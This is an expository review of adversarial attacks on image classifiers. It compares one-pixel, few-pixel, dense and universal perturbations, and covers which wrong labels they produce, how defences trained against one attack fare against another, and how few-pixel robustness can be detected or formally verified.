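On most ordinary photographs, all nine one-pixel attacks fail, and the remaining photographs can typically be misclassified as only one or two wrong classes. With three or five pixels, the attacker can reach about four classes, and Su and colleagues found a considerable number of images that could be misclassified as any of eight. For one picture of a dog, changing a single pixel was enough to produce any of the other nine classes, each with a probability of nearly 100%.

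As an attack gets stronger, the pairs of correct and wrong labels depend less on the network and more on the attacker's choice of target. An attack that can barely succeed reaches only the class the network most easily confuses with the correct one, while an attack that can reach every class produces whichever wrong label the attacker chose.

### Every possible one-pixel change, on simple images

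A heat map made with a search algorithm may miss pairs because the search failed to find the right pixel. Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples*, avoided this by using images simple enough that they could try every pixel. The images are black and white, 16 to 80 pixels per side, and show a single line through the centre, representing a surgical instrument. Images with the line at an angle between 0° and 40° belong to one class, and the rest belong to the other.

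Kügler and colleagues generated every line their settings allowed and trained 75 small convolutional networks, each on a complete set of lines for one image size and angle step. All the networks reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then flipped each pixel of each image in turn, producing about 70 million altered images per network for the largest set.

Every network gave some wrong labels, but only for lines close to 0° or 40°, where the two classes meet. No single-pixel flip changed the label of a line well inside its class. This supports the idea that one-pixel attacks depend on thin margins. Every pixel was tried, so a failed search can't explain why the other images resisted. Larger images were also harder to fool.

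More surprisingly, most of the harmful pixels were some distance from the line, so flipping them did not make the line look more like one from the other class. No single flip could have produced a real line of the other class, because two different lines always differ in at least two pixels. A wrong label can therefore be the nearest class even though the change adds nothing that resembles that class. By the same logic, a pixel that changes the label from cat to dog need not look like part of a dog.

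The training images for these networks contained no stray pixels, so nothing in training taught the networks to ignore one. The pattern may therefore be weaker in networks trained on photographs. The experiment also had only two classes, so it can't show which of several wrong labels a changed pixel would tend to produce.

### Dense attacks on ImageNet and the clean image's top five

ImageNet has many closely related classes, including over a hundred kinds of dog, so an attacked image has many similar classes it could be mislabelled as. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined how often this happens. They took 19,025 images that five convolutional networks and two transformers all labelled correctly, and attacked them with PGD, limited to a change of 38 out of 255 per feature, and with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. They then looked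 at altered images that were made using one network and also fooled another.

In 71.1% of 289,244 such cases, the wrong label was among the five that the fooled network had ranked highest for the clean image, and in 59.6% it was among the top three. The correct class ranked first, so the top five included only four of the 999 wrong labels. If all wrong labels were equally likely, the attacks would have produced one of those four about 0.4% of the time.

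Ozbulak and colleagues also checked whether the wrong and correct labels belonged to the same group in ImageNet's hierarchy, which sorts classes by meaning. The table shows five of the groups. The "by chance" column is calculated as if every wrong label were equally likely.

| Group | Classes | Wrong label in same group | By chance | Wrong label in clean top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
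| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Aircraft | 4 | 15.4% | 0.3% | 62.2% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

The attacks mostly changed the labels of animals to those of related animals. They almost never changed a mechanism's label to that of another mechanism, but the wrong labels for mechanisms were among the network's top five predictions for the clean image nearly as often as those for animals. The network evidently treats mechanisms as similar to classes that the hierarchy doesn't group with them. A class's rank in the clean prediction is therefore a better guide to the wrong label than how close its meaning is to that of the correct class.

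Ozbulak and colleagues doubt that mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as a successful attack, because the error is plausible and hardly comparable to misreading a road sign. If such errors don't count, many untargeted success rates on ImageNet are too high. CIFAR-10 rates are less affected because all its dogs share one class, though mistaking a cat for a dog may be a milder version of the same problem.

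The result does not show that dense attacks can reach only nearby labels. The attacks targeted a specific class on the first network, and such attacks seldom produce the same class on a second one. On the second network, the perturbation may act more like a general disturbance that shifts the prediction to the class that was already second most likely. A dense attack that can use the gradients of the network it is attacking has much more control over which wrong label it produces.

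The two attacks gave almost the same result: 71.5% of the wrong labels were in the top five for PGD and 70.5% for the L2 attack. An L2 budget allows more concentrated changes than an L∞ budget, but this extra concentration made no visible difference to the rank of the wrong label. Both attacks still change far more than one pixel, and Su and colleagues didn't report ranks for their one-pixel attack. On ImageNet they recorded only whether the label changed, so their study has no original-target pairs to compare with these.

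### One dense change for every image

Some dense attacks produce a completely different pattern, in which images of many unrelated classes all get the same wrong label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation that would fool a network on most images. Their method takes a set of training images one at a time and does the following:

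1. Add the current perturbation to the image. If the label changes, go on to the next image.
2. If it doesn't, find the smallest extra change that pushes the image across a border, and add it to the perturbation.
3. Bring the perturbation back within its budget, for example a limit of 10 out of 255 per feature.
4. Go through the set again until the perturbation fools enough of the images.

With that limit, the perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new ImageNet images, depending on the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received from GoogLeNet, a convolutional network. The arrows formed separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster pointed to a single central label. A table of original-target pairs would be far from symmetric, with most of the counts in a few columns.

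The attack in *FG-UAP* (2022) pushes the outputs of the network's last hidden layer away from their original direction and has no target label. Even so, the most common label made up 93% of the predictions on attacked images for VGG16 and VGG19, 86% for ResNet152, 51% for ResNet50 and 35% for AlexNet. For both VGG networks and GoogLeNet, that label was brain coral. Every network tested gave its most common label to the perturbation alone as well.

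Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so a perturbation can push an image into one from almost anywhere. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) proposes that the perturbation contains strong patterns of its own, which override those of the photograph. When a network processed the altered images, its layers showed lower entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and it seemed to reach a classification at an earlier layer than usual.

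Part of the effect would occur even in a linear classifier, where a fixed perturbation adds the same amount to a class's score for every image. Suppose it adds 5 to the score for brain coral and at most 1 to any other class. The classifier will then label as brain coral every image whose original top class led brain coral by less than 4. An attack fitted to each image separately can instead raise the score of whichever class is closest to the top one.

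The dominant labels therefore probably come from reusing one perturbation rather than from changing every pixel. Ozbulak and colleagues' attacks were also dense, but they fitted each perturbation to its image, and most of the wrong labels were already among the classifier's top five predictions for that image. Universal perturbations differ from ordinary one-pixel attacks both in being reused and in changing every pixel, so comparing the two would not show which difference affects the labels. A fairer comparison for universal perturbations would be changing the same pixel to the same colour in thousands of photographs, which might also favour a few labels.

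Similarity between classes still has some effect on the wrong labels a universal perturbation produces. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), a later paper with the same main title, repeated the analysis on VOC2012, a smaller set of photographs. It again found dominant labels, but also strong links between classes in the same category, such as cat and dog.

Dominant labels are the easiest targets for a dense attack, but an attacker who can compute gradients can choose others. *FG-UAP* added a target to its attack on VGG16 and tested ten randomly chosen classes. For each class, a single perturbation sent 73% to 84% of images to the target label. When the target was brain coral, the share was 94%.

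### Classes that are easy to attack either way

Images of some classes are easier to attack than others, and these classes are largely the same for both attacks. Kotyan and Vargas tested the few-pixel and the dense attack, each at levels 1 and 10. In all four cases, images of birds and cats were easier to attack than images of frogs and trucks. They attribute this to the borders of similar classes lying close together.

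That explanation fits cats, which resemble dogs, but it fits trucks less well, because trucks resemble automobiles and so should also be easy to attack. The sample was also small. With 100 random images in ten classes, each class had about ten, so one image could change a class's rate by about ten percentage points. The agreement between the two attacks is still some evidence that a class's margins matter more than how the attack distributes its changes.

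Classes also differ in their resistance to universal perturbations. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), an attack on VGG-16 fooled 46% of ImageNet images on average, but less than 20% in each of 77 classes and more than 80% in each of 37. If each rate was measured on about 50 images, the usual number per class in ImageNet's validation set, chance alone would put hardly any classes that far from the average.

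Two attacks can succeed easily on the same classes and still produce different wrong labels. Both might fool the classifier on most cat images, but one might get them labeled as dogs and the other as frogs. Checking for such differences requires both attacks' labels for the same images, and a literature search found no study that compares them. Kotyan and Vargas came closest, running both attacks on the same images with the same search method, but they compared only which images each attack succeeded on.

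Their altered images would be enough for a first test. On ResNet at level 10, both attacks succeeded on about 75 of the 100 images, so one could count how often they produced the same wrong label. The count would need a baseline, such as the agreement between two runs of the same attack, since a random search may find a different label each time. Testing a true one-pixel attack would require a much larger sample, because it fooled ResNet on only 12 of the 100 images.

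### Whether people can guess the wrong label

If a perturbation adds something that resembles the wrong class, people might be able to guess the classifier's label. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told online participants that a machine had given some pictures surprising labels and asked them to work out what the labels were. Several of the experiments used meaningless patterns that networks recognise as objects, but two, which are more relevant here, used altered versions of ordinary images.

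One of these experiments showed 100 handwritten digits altered by the saliency-map attack of Papernot and colleagues, which changed up to 14% of the pixels. Participants had to guess the machine's wrong label for each digit. 89% of participants did better than chance, and participants agreed with the machine more often than chance on 73% of the digits. The other experiment used 22 photographs with a small patch of noise in the bottom right corner, covering about 2% of the pixels. Participants chose between the machine's label and a random one. 87% of them did better than chance, and participants agreed with the machine more often than chance on every photograph.

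A person can count as beating chance by being right slightly more than half the time, so these percentages don't measure accuracy. The patches in the photographs also sometimes look like small objects from the wrong class, as the attack's designers had noted.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, dispute the broader conclusion. They reanalysed data from an earlier study and ran five experiments of their own, and they report that people agree with networks much less, and less consistently, than that study had claimed. The agreement depended on the choice of images and the design of the test. For some well-known ways of making adversarial images, they found no agreement.

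Zhou and Firestone didn't test dense changes, and they doubt that people could guess the resulting labels. Their example is a well-known photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after a dense attack. They don't expect anyone to see a gibbon in it, even with only two labels to choose from. They argue that this may reflect the limits of human eyesight more than a difference in how people and networks recognise objects, because many dense changes are too faint to see or even to display on a monitor.

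They didn't test one-pixel changes either. The obstacle would be different, because a person may see the pixel clearly but can hardly find the shape of a dog in it. Participants might still guess well because "dog" is a sensible answer for any picture of a cat. A test would therefore need a second group who see only the unaltered pictures and guess what a machine would most likely mistake them for. If both groups did equally well, the first group would have learned nothing about the wrong label from the pixel.

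## Whether a defence against one attack protects against the other

If dense and few-pixel attacks exploit the same weakness in a network, training the network to resist one should also help against the other. If they exploit different weaknesses, developers have to train and test for each separately, because a network that resists dense attacks very well could still fail when a few pixels change. If the attacks are two ends of one scale, a defence should work best against attacks similar to the one used in training and less well against those further away.

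### Networks defended against dense attacks

Kotyan and Vargas ran their few-pixel and dense attacks on the undefended networks and on three defended versions of ResNet. The first was adversarially trained on images from PGD, a dense attack. The second was trained on images smoothed by total variance minimisation, which reduces the differences between neighbouring pixels. The third used feature squeezing, which simplifies the image, for instance by using fewer shades of each colour. The table gives the attacks' success rates at levels 1, 3, 5 and 10. The level is the number of pixels changed for few-pixel attacks and the largest change per feature for dense attacks.

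| Version of ResNet | Accuracy without attack | Dense attack | Few-pixel attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 92.67% | 33%, 71%, 76%, 83% | 12%, 52%, 73%, 85% |
| Trained on PGD images | 87.11% | 3%, 12%, 25%, 57% | 22%, 52%, 66%, 86% |
| Total variance minimisation | 47.55% | 4%, 4%, 6%, 14% | 16%, 12%, 20%, 24% |
| Feature squeezing | 92.37% | 26%, 63%, 66%, 74% | 17%, 49%, 69%, 78% |

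PGD training cut the dense attack's success rate by 26 to 59 percentage points but made almost no difference to the few-pixel attack. Changing one pixel worked more often on the defended network, 22% of the time compared with 12%. With only 100 images, that gap could be chance, and the undefended ResNet's rate was 29% on the study's other set of images. The training probably didn't make the network more vulnerable to one-pixel changes, but it didn't protect it either. Kotyan and Vargas note that PGD is an L∞ attack and suggest that an attack whose bias differs from that of the training images can easily succeed.

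Protection also weakened within the same norm. Mądry and colleagues, who developed this training method, used a limit of 8 on CIFAR-10. If Kotyan and Vargas kept that limit, the dense attack at level 10 made larger changes than any in training, which would help explain its 57% success rate.

Total variance minimisation gave low success rates for both attacks, but it also halved the network's accuracy. Multiplying that accuracy by the share of attacks that failed gives about 36% correct labels under a ten-pixel attack, compared with 14% for the undefended network. Under a one-pixel attack, it gives 40% compared with 82%. The defence was therefore worth its cost only against strong attacks. (The three-pixel attack did worse than the one-pixel attack on this network, although it can make all the same changes, so the search must have missed some successes.)

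Both attacks succeeded at similar rates against feature squeezing, and these rates were close to those for the undefended network. Kotyan and Vargas interpret the similarity between the attacks as a lack of bias in the defence, but a defence that does little against either attack will always appear unbiased by this measure.

### Why the two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that in one simple setting no classifier can resist both dense and concentrated changes. Each input has the label +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong feature usually equals the label and otherwise equals its negative. Each of the other, weaker features is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred slightly above zero for the label +1 and slightly below zero for −1.

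Suppose the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak features, each centred on 0.03 or −0.03 depending on the label. One weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label. But the sum of all of them is centred on 300 or −300 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. A dense attack can shift every feature by 0.06, and a concentrated attack can shift one feature by 2.

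| Classifier | No attack | Dense attack | Concentrated attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses only the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Adds up the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

No classifier can avoid this conflict by combining both kinds of feature. When the dense attack changes an input labelled +1, the strong feature still points to +1, but the weak features look like those of a −1 input. When the concentrated attack changes an input labelled −1, it flips the strong feature to +1 and leaves the weak features unchanged. The two altered inputs come from the same distribution, so any classifier outputs +1 equally often for both, which is correct only for the first. The same happens with the labels reversed. A classifier's accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to 100%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

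Tramèr and Boneh state the theorem for L∞ and L1 budgets, but the concentrated attack in their proof changes only one feature, so the result also holds for a single-feature attack if that feature can change by 2.

The conflict depends on the budgets. If the concentrated attack could move a feature by only 0.9, it couldn't reverse the sign of the strong feature, and a classifier that used only that feature would be 95% accurate under both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their data are much simpler than real images, though they suggest that networks learn superficial patterns with some of the same properties. The theorem therefore shows how a conflict could arise, but not that one must arise in photographs.

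### How large the conflict is in trained networks

To measure the conflict, Tramèr and Boneh trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 against attacks with an L∞ limit of 4, an L1 limit of 2,000, or both. The L1 limit allows any change to two pixels, since turning one pixel from black to white changes its values by a total of 765. To train against both attacks, they used either both altered versions of each image or only the one with the higher loss. In the table, an image counts as correct under "both" only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in both norms.

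| Training | No attack | L∞ attacks | L1 attacks | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, all altered images | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, higher loss only | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Training against L1 attacks protected against L∞ attacks much better than the reverse. The L1-trained network was 53.4% accurate under L∞ attacks, while the L∞-trained network was only 16.4% accurate under L1 attacks. This may be partly because the L1 training used an attack, SLIDE, that changed between 0.5% and 20% of the features at each step, with the share chosen at random for each attack. The network was therefore trained on fairly spread-out changes as well as concentrated ones.

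Without any conflict, a single network could have matched the best specialist in each norm and reached 66.2% accuracy under both. The best combined network reached 61.1%, so the measured conflict is real but far milder than the one in the theorem. The combined networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, and Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised images because they couldn't find patterns that withstand both attacks.

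For about 6% of the images, attacks fooled the best combined network under only one of the two norms. Tramèr and Boneh take the large overlap as a hint that some images are easier to classify robustly under any attack. This fits the role of margins in the earlier experiments.

An attacker could also mix the attacks, for example by using half of each budget on the same image. On a linear classifier, this does no better than the stronger attack alone, because the mixture's effect is an average of the two separate effects. Mixed attacks lowered the best combined network's accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%, so the linear result carried over fairly well.

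#### A defence that ignores small changes

Results on MNIST digits show more clearly how resistance to dense attacks can leave a network vulnerable to changes in a few pixels. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3 of the pixel range. In its first layer, most kernels had very small weights, while three acted as thresholds that output zero until a pixel's brightness passed about 0.3 or 0.7.

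Most pixels in an image of a digit are black. A dense attack can raise them to 0.3, which is too low to pass either threshold, so the thresholded outputs stay at zero. Changing a single black pixel to white passes both thresholds and produces a large output. Training the network to be insensitive to small changes therefore gives no protection against large ones.

The thresholds also make this weakness hard to find with attacks that use gradients. A small change to a black pixel doesn't affect a threshold's output, so the gradient there is zero and doesn't show that a larger change would make the output jump. Researchers call this gradient masking. The network's accuracy was 66.9% under SLIDE but only 15.0% under the Pointwise Attack, which looks for changes to a few pixels and uses no gradients. A network with no defence kept 72.1% accuracy under the Pointwise Attack, so the L∞ training had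 made the network much more vulnerable to it.

On CIFAR-10, L∞ training had the opposite effect and raised accuracy under the Pointwise Attack from 29.6% to 52.7%. Photographs contain many intermediate shades, so a network can't rely on thresholds as much. A dense defence can therefore help, harm or make no difference, depending on the images and the few-pixel attack, but the MNIST result is a strong reason to include an attack that doesn't use gradients in any test.

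### Training against several norms at once

Attacking each training image separately in every norm is slow, and it can leave a network much stronger against one norm than another. Maini, Wong and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combine the norms inside a single attack, which they call multi steepest descent. For each training image, it works as follows:

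1. Start with no perturbation.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
3. From the current perturbation, make three candidates by taking a step suited to L∞, one suited to L2 and one suited to L1.
4. Project each candidate onto its own norm's budget.
5. Run the network on all three candidates and keep the one with the highest loss.
6. Return to step 2 until the planned number of steps is done, then train the network on the final image.

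The attack can therefore switch norms between steps. If an L2 step does the most damage at first and an L1 step does the most later, the attack uses both, whereas separate attacks would each use only one norm.

Maini and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with limits of about 8 for L∞, 128 for L2 and 3,060 for L1. The L1 limit is exactly enough to turn four pixels from black to white, so it allows any change to four pixels. The table shows accuracy under each set of attacks.

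| Training | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Separate attacks, highest loss | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Separate attacks, all images | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

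Against L1 attacks, the L2-trained network had 46.6% accuracy and the L∞-trained network had 16.0%. This fits the one-scale view, since L2 perturbations lie between the other two. Compared with training on L∞ alone, multi steepest descent lowered accuracy against L∞ attacks by less than three points and raised it against L1 attacks by 37 points. With these budgets, a network can evidently learn much of both kinds of robustness.

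The L1-trained network resisted the gradient attack used in its training reasonably well, but it failed badly against attacks that use only the label. Tramèr and Boneh's L1 training, by contrast, had worked well. Training against a norm therefore does not guarantee robustness in that norm, and a poor training attack can make two kinds of robustness look less compatible than they are.

These results date from 2019 and 2020, and stronger L1 attacks have appeared since. Zhong and Liu (2024) report in *Sparse-PGD* that later work found L1 attacks that can fool networks with spread-out changes SLIDE doesn't find, so the older accuracies under L1 may be too high. Newer studies still find that the training norm matters. Duhme and colleagues trained networks with p between 1 and 2, which forced near-L1 attacks to change far more pixels. Shirian and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks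 differ widely in how concentrated an L1 attack has to be.

### Training against few-pixel attacks

Training against L1 attacks covers few-pixel changes only indirectly, because the same L1 budget also allows many small changes. Training on few-pixel attacks is more direct, but it needs a fast attack because the network changes after every batch and the perturbations have to be recomputed. For one run through the CIFAR-10 training set, a black-box search with 1,000 queries per image would take 50 million forward passes, while a 20-step gradient attack takes a million forward and a million backward passes.

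Ordinary PGD works poorly with a pixel limit. The average of two allowed L∞ perturbations is also allowed, so the attack can move gradually from one to the other. But the average of changes to two different pixels alters both, which breaks a one-pixel limit. The attack therefore has to jump to a better pixel, and a version that projects back to the permitted number of pixels after each step tends to get stuck.

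Zhong and Liu get around this by separating the question of where to change the image from the question of how much. Their attack does the following:

1. Give every pixel a random colour change and a random location score.
2. Select the pixels with the highest location scores, as many as the budget allows, and apply their colour changes to the image.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss.
4. Move the colour changes by a fixed step according to the signs of the gradient, within the valid range.
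5. Raise the location scores of pixels whose colour changes would increase the loss, and lower the others.
6. If the same pixels stay selected for three rounds and the label is still correct, draw new random location scores.
7. Return to step 2 until the label is wrong or the steps run out.

The location scores can change gradually even though the selection can't. The score of a pixel just below the cut-off rises a little in each round until that pixel replaces a selected one. In step 4, one version of the attack adjusts only the selected pixels' colours, while another adjusts every pixel's colour, weighted by its location score. The second version explores more, because a pixel can acquire a harmful colour before it is selected. Zhong and Liu run both versions, since each succeeds where the other fails.

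They report that networks trained with this attack resist various sparse attacks better than the other robust networks in their comparison, including those trained with the projected version of PGD. This doesn't show how well such a network withstands dense attacks. The closest evidence is Tramèr and Boneh's L1-trained network, whose 53.4% accuracy under L∞ attacks suggests that some protection may carry over. But SLIDE changes at least 15 features at each step on CIFAR-10, so training against changes to only a few pixels could give a different result.

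### Processing the image before classifying it

A defence can also clean the image first instead of changing the network. A median filter works particularly well against isolated changed pixels. It replaces each of a pixel's colour values with the median of the nine values in the 3 × 3 block around it. If an attacker turns one pixel of a grey sky from 180 to 255, the other eight values are still close to 180, so the median is too, and the white dot disappears. Even if four of the nine values are changed, the result stays within the range of the other five.

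Averaging the nine values instead would shrink the dot's change from 75 to about 8 but spread it over nine pixels, leaving the total change the same. The median filter can also let dense changes through. If an attacker raises all nine values by 8, their median rises by 8 too. When some values rise and others fall, the filter usually reduces the change, but an attacker who knows about the filter can choose a pattern that it doesn't remove.

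The same attacker can defeat the filter by changing five of the nine pixels in one block, which is enough to control its median. The filter also removes real details, such as a ship's mast one pixel wide, because the mast fills only three of the nine pixels in a block. This matters most for small images such as those in CIFAR-10, where one pixel can be a meaningful part of the object.

Rounding pixel values to fewer shades erases many of a dense attack's small changes but enlarges the others. With eight shades per colour, the levels lie about 36 apart, so a change of 8 leaves 78% of evenly spread values at the same level and moves the other 22% by 36. The average change is still 8, and a linear score moves about as far as before. Rounding works much better against dense attacks on MNIST, where nearly every pixel starts close to black or white. Rounding to those two levels erases any dense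 change of less than about half the range, but it doesn't undo a one-pixel change from black to white. Kotyan and Vargas give one set of results for feature squeezing as a whole, so they don't separate the effects of smoothing and rounding.

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, use sparse principal component analysis to replace the image with a short list of weighted sums, each of which depends on only a small share of the features. They prove that for a linear classifier on top of these sums, no L∞ change of ε can alter the label if the margin is greater than ε times the sum of the absolute combined weights. Sparser weights tend to lower that sum. In tests on MNIST and a two-class version of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell more slowly under strong attacks than with ordinary, dense principal component analysis.

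A simple example suggests that concentrating weight on fewer features, which weakens dense attacks, might strengthen few-pixel attacks. The method scales the weights in each sum so that their squares add up to 1. If 3,072 features share the weight equally, each has a weight of 0.018 and the absolute weights add up to 55. If only 30 features share it, each has a weight of 0.18 and the total is 5.5. This makes a dense attack ten times weaker and a single-feature attack ten times stronger. A real classifier combines several such sums, which could soften the effect, and the proofs by Steunou and colleagues cover only L∞ and L2 changes.

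### Detecting attacked images

A system can raise an alarm about an attacked image instead of correcting it. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of incoming images differs from a reference set of clean ones. It compares the outputs of one of the network's last layers using two statistics. The first measures how widely the outputs for the batch are spread. The second measures how the outputs change when random noise is added to each image, because attacked images often lie close to a border between classes and are less stable.

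To decide how large a difference is suspicious, the method mixes the reference and incoming images, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and computes the statistic for each split. It raises an alarm if the real difference exceeds nearly all the values from the random splits. With a threshold at the top 5%, clean batches from the same source as the reference set cause an alarm about 5% of the time.

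Earlier detectors of this kind needed large batches. In one test, the standard statistic detected 91% of batches of 100 attacked images but 59% of batches of 20. Zhou and colleagues report that their method detects almost every attack with an L∞ limit of 4 from a batch of ten images. They also tested limits down to 1 and batches in which only 20% of the images were attacked. They highlight the L∞ and L2 norms, so these detection rates may not hold for attacks that change only a few pixels.

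The method may also work on few-pixel attacks, since they too leave many images close to a border. But a successful one-pixel attack often starts from an image with a thin margin, and such an image may look much like an ordinary ambiguous photograph. The search for the pixel could be easier to detect than the finished image, because it sends thousands of nearly identical copies of one image, and their outputs would vary far less than those of normal traffic. But an attacker who builds the image on a substitute network needs to send only one copy.

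The test flags a batch without identifying which images in it were attacked. It can also flag harmless differences, such as photographs from a new camera, so a person or another defence still has to determine what caused an alarm.

### What can be proved about few-pixel changes

A network that survives every attack in a test may still fail under a better one. A verifier instead tries to prove that no allowed change can alter the label. For few-pixel changes, this is difficult mainly because there are so many ways to choose the pixels.

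| Pixels changed | 28 × 28 image | 32 × 32 image | 224 × 224 image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 784 | 1,024 | 50,176 |
| 2 | 306,936 | 523,776 | 1.3 billion |
| 3 | 80 million | 178 million | 21 trillion |
| 4 | 15.6 billion | 45.5 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 9.3 trillion | 2.6 × 10²¹ |

On an MNIST digit, going from one pixel to two multiplies the number of pixel sets by about 390, and going from four to five multiplies it by 156. Each set also allows a huge number of colours, which a verifier checks together. It lets the chosen pixels take any valid value, keeps the others fixed, and calculates limits on the class scores layer by layer. If those limits guarantee that the correct class stays ahead, no choice of colours for those pixels can change the classification.

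A verifier can also check many sets of pixels together. If it proves that a group of 50 pixels can take any values without changing the label, it has covered all 2.1 million sets of five pixels within that group. A collection of groups that contains every possible set of five is called a covering design. For an MNIST digit, a covering design needs at least 1.15 million groups of 50, or about 32,000 groups of 100. Larger groups mean fewer checks, but each check is more likely to fail because more pixels can change at once.

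An earlier verifier, Calzone, starts with large groups of pixels and divides any that fail into smaller ones. If a group of five fails, it uses an exact solver, which either finds a harmful change or proves that none exists. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduces CoVerD, which allows groups of different sizes. CoVerD chooses a design by predicting how many groups of each size it will contain, then builds the groups only as needed, which saves time and memory.

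*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem differently. It first replaces the network's margin with a weighted sum of the features that is never larger than the true margin. The worst five-pixel change to this sum is easy to find by working out how much each pixel could lower it and adding up the five largest amounts. If the sum stays above zero after that change, the image is safe, and the verifier doesn't have to list any sets of pixels.

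When this limit is too loose, the method can fix one of the changed pixels and calculate a tighter limit for the rest. On an MNIST digit, one successful check with one pixel fixed covers 15.5 billion sets of five pixels, and 784 such checks would cover every set. If a check fails, the method fixes a second pixel, then a third, until it finds a proof or has fixed all five, at which point it calls the exact solver. It can also use covering designs to fix groups of pixels, and it samples a few cases beforehand to estimate which plan will be fastest.

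Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks on 100 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 10 from CIFAR-10. With up to five changed pixels, the method verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, in an average of 75 seconds, and 85.9% on convolutional networks, in an average of 151 seconds. The best earlier verifier reached 42.5% and 61.4%. These rates measure how often the verifier finishes a proof, not how many images resist few-pixel attacks in general.

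Exact verification could show how many of the failed one-pixel searches on CIFAR-10 missed a change that would have fooled the network. Each image has 1,024 pixels, so there are 1,024 cases to check, each with three colour values free to vary. Each case would still be hard to solve for a large network. A proof would cover only one-pixel changes, so the network could still fail under a dense attack.
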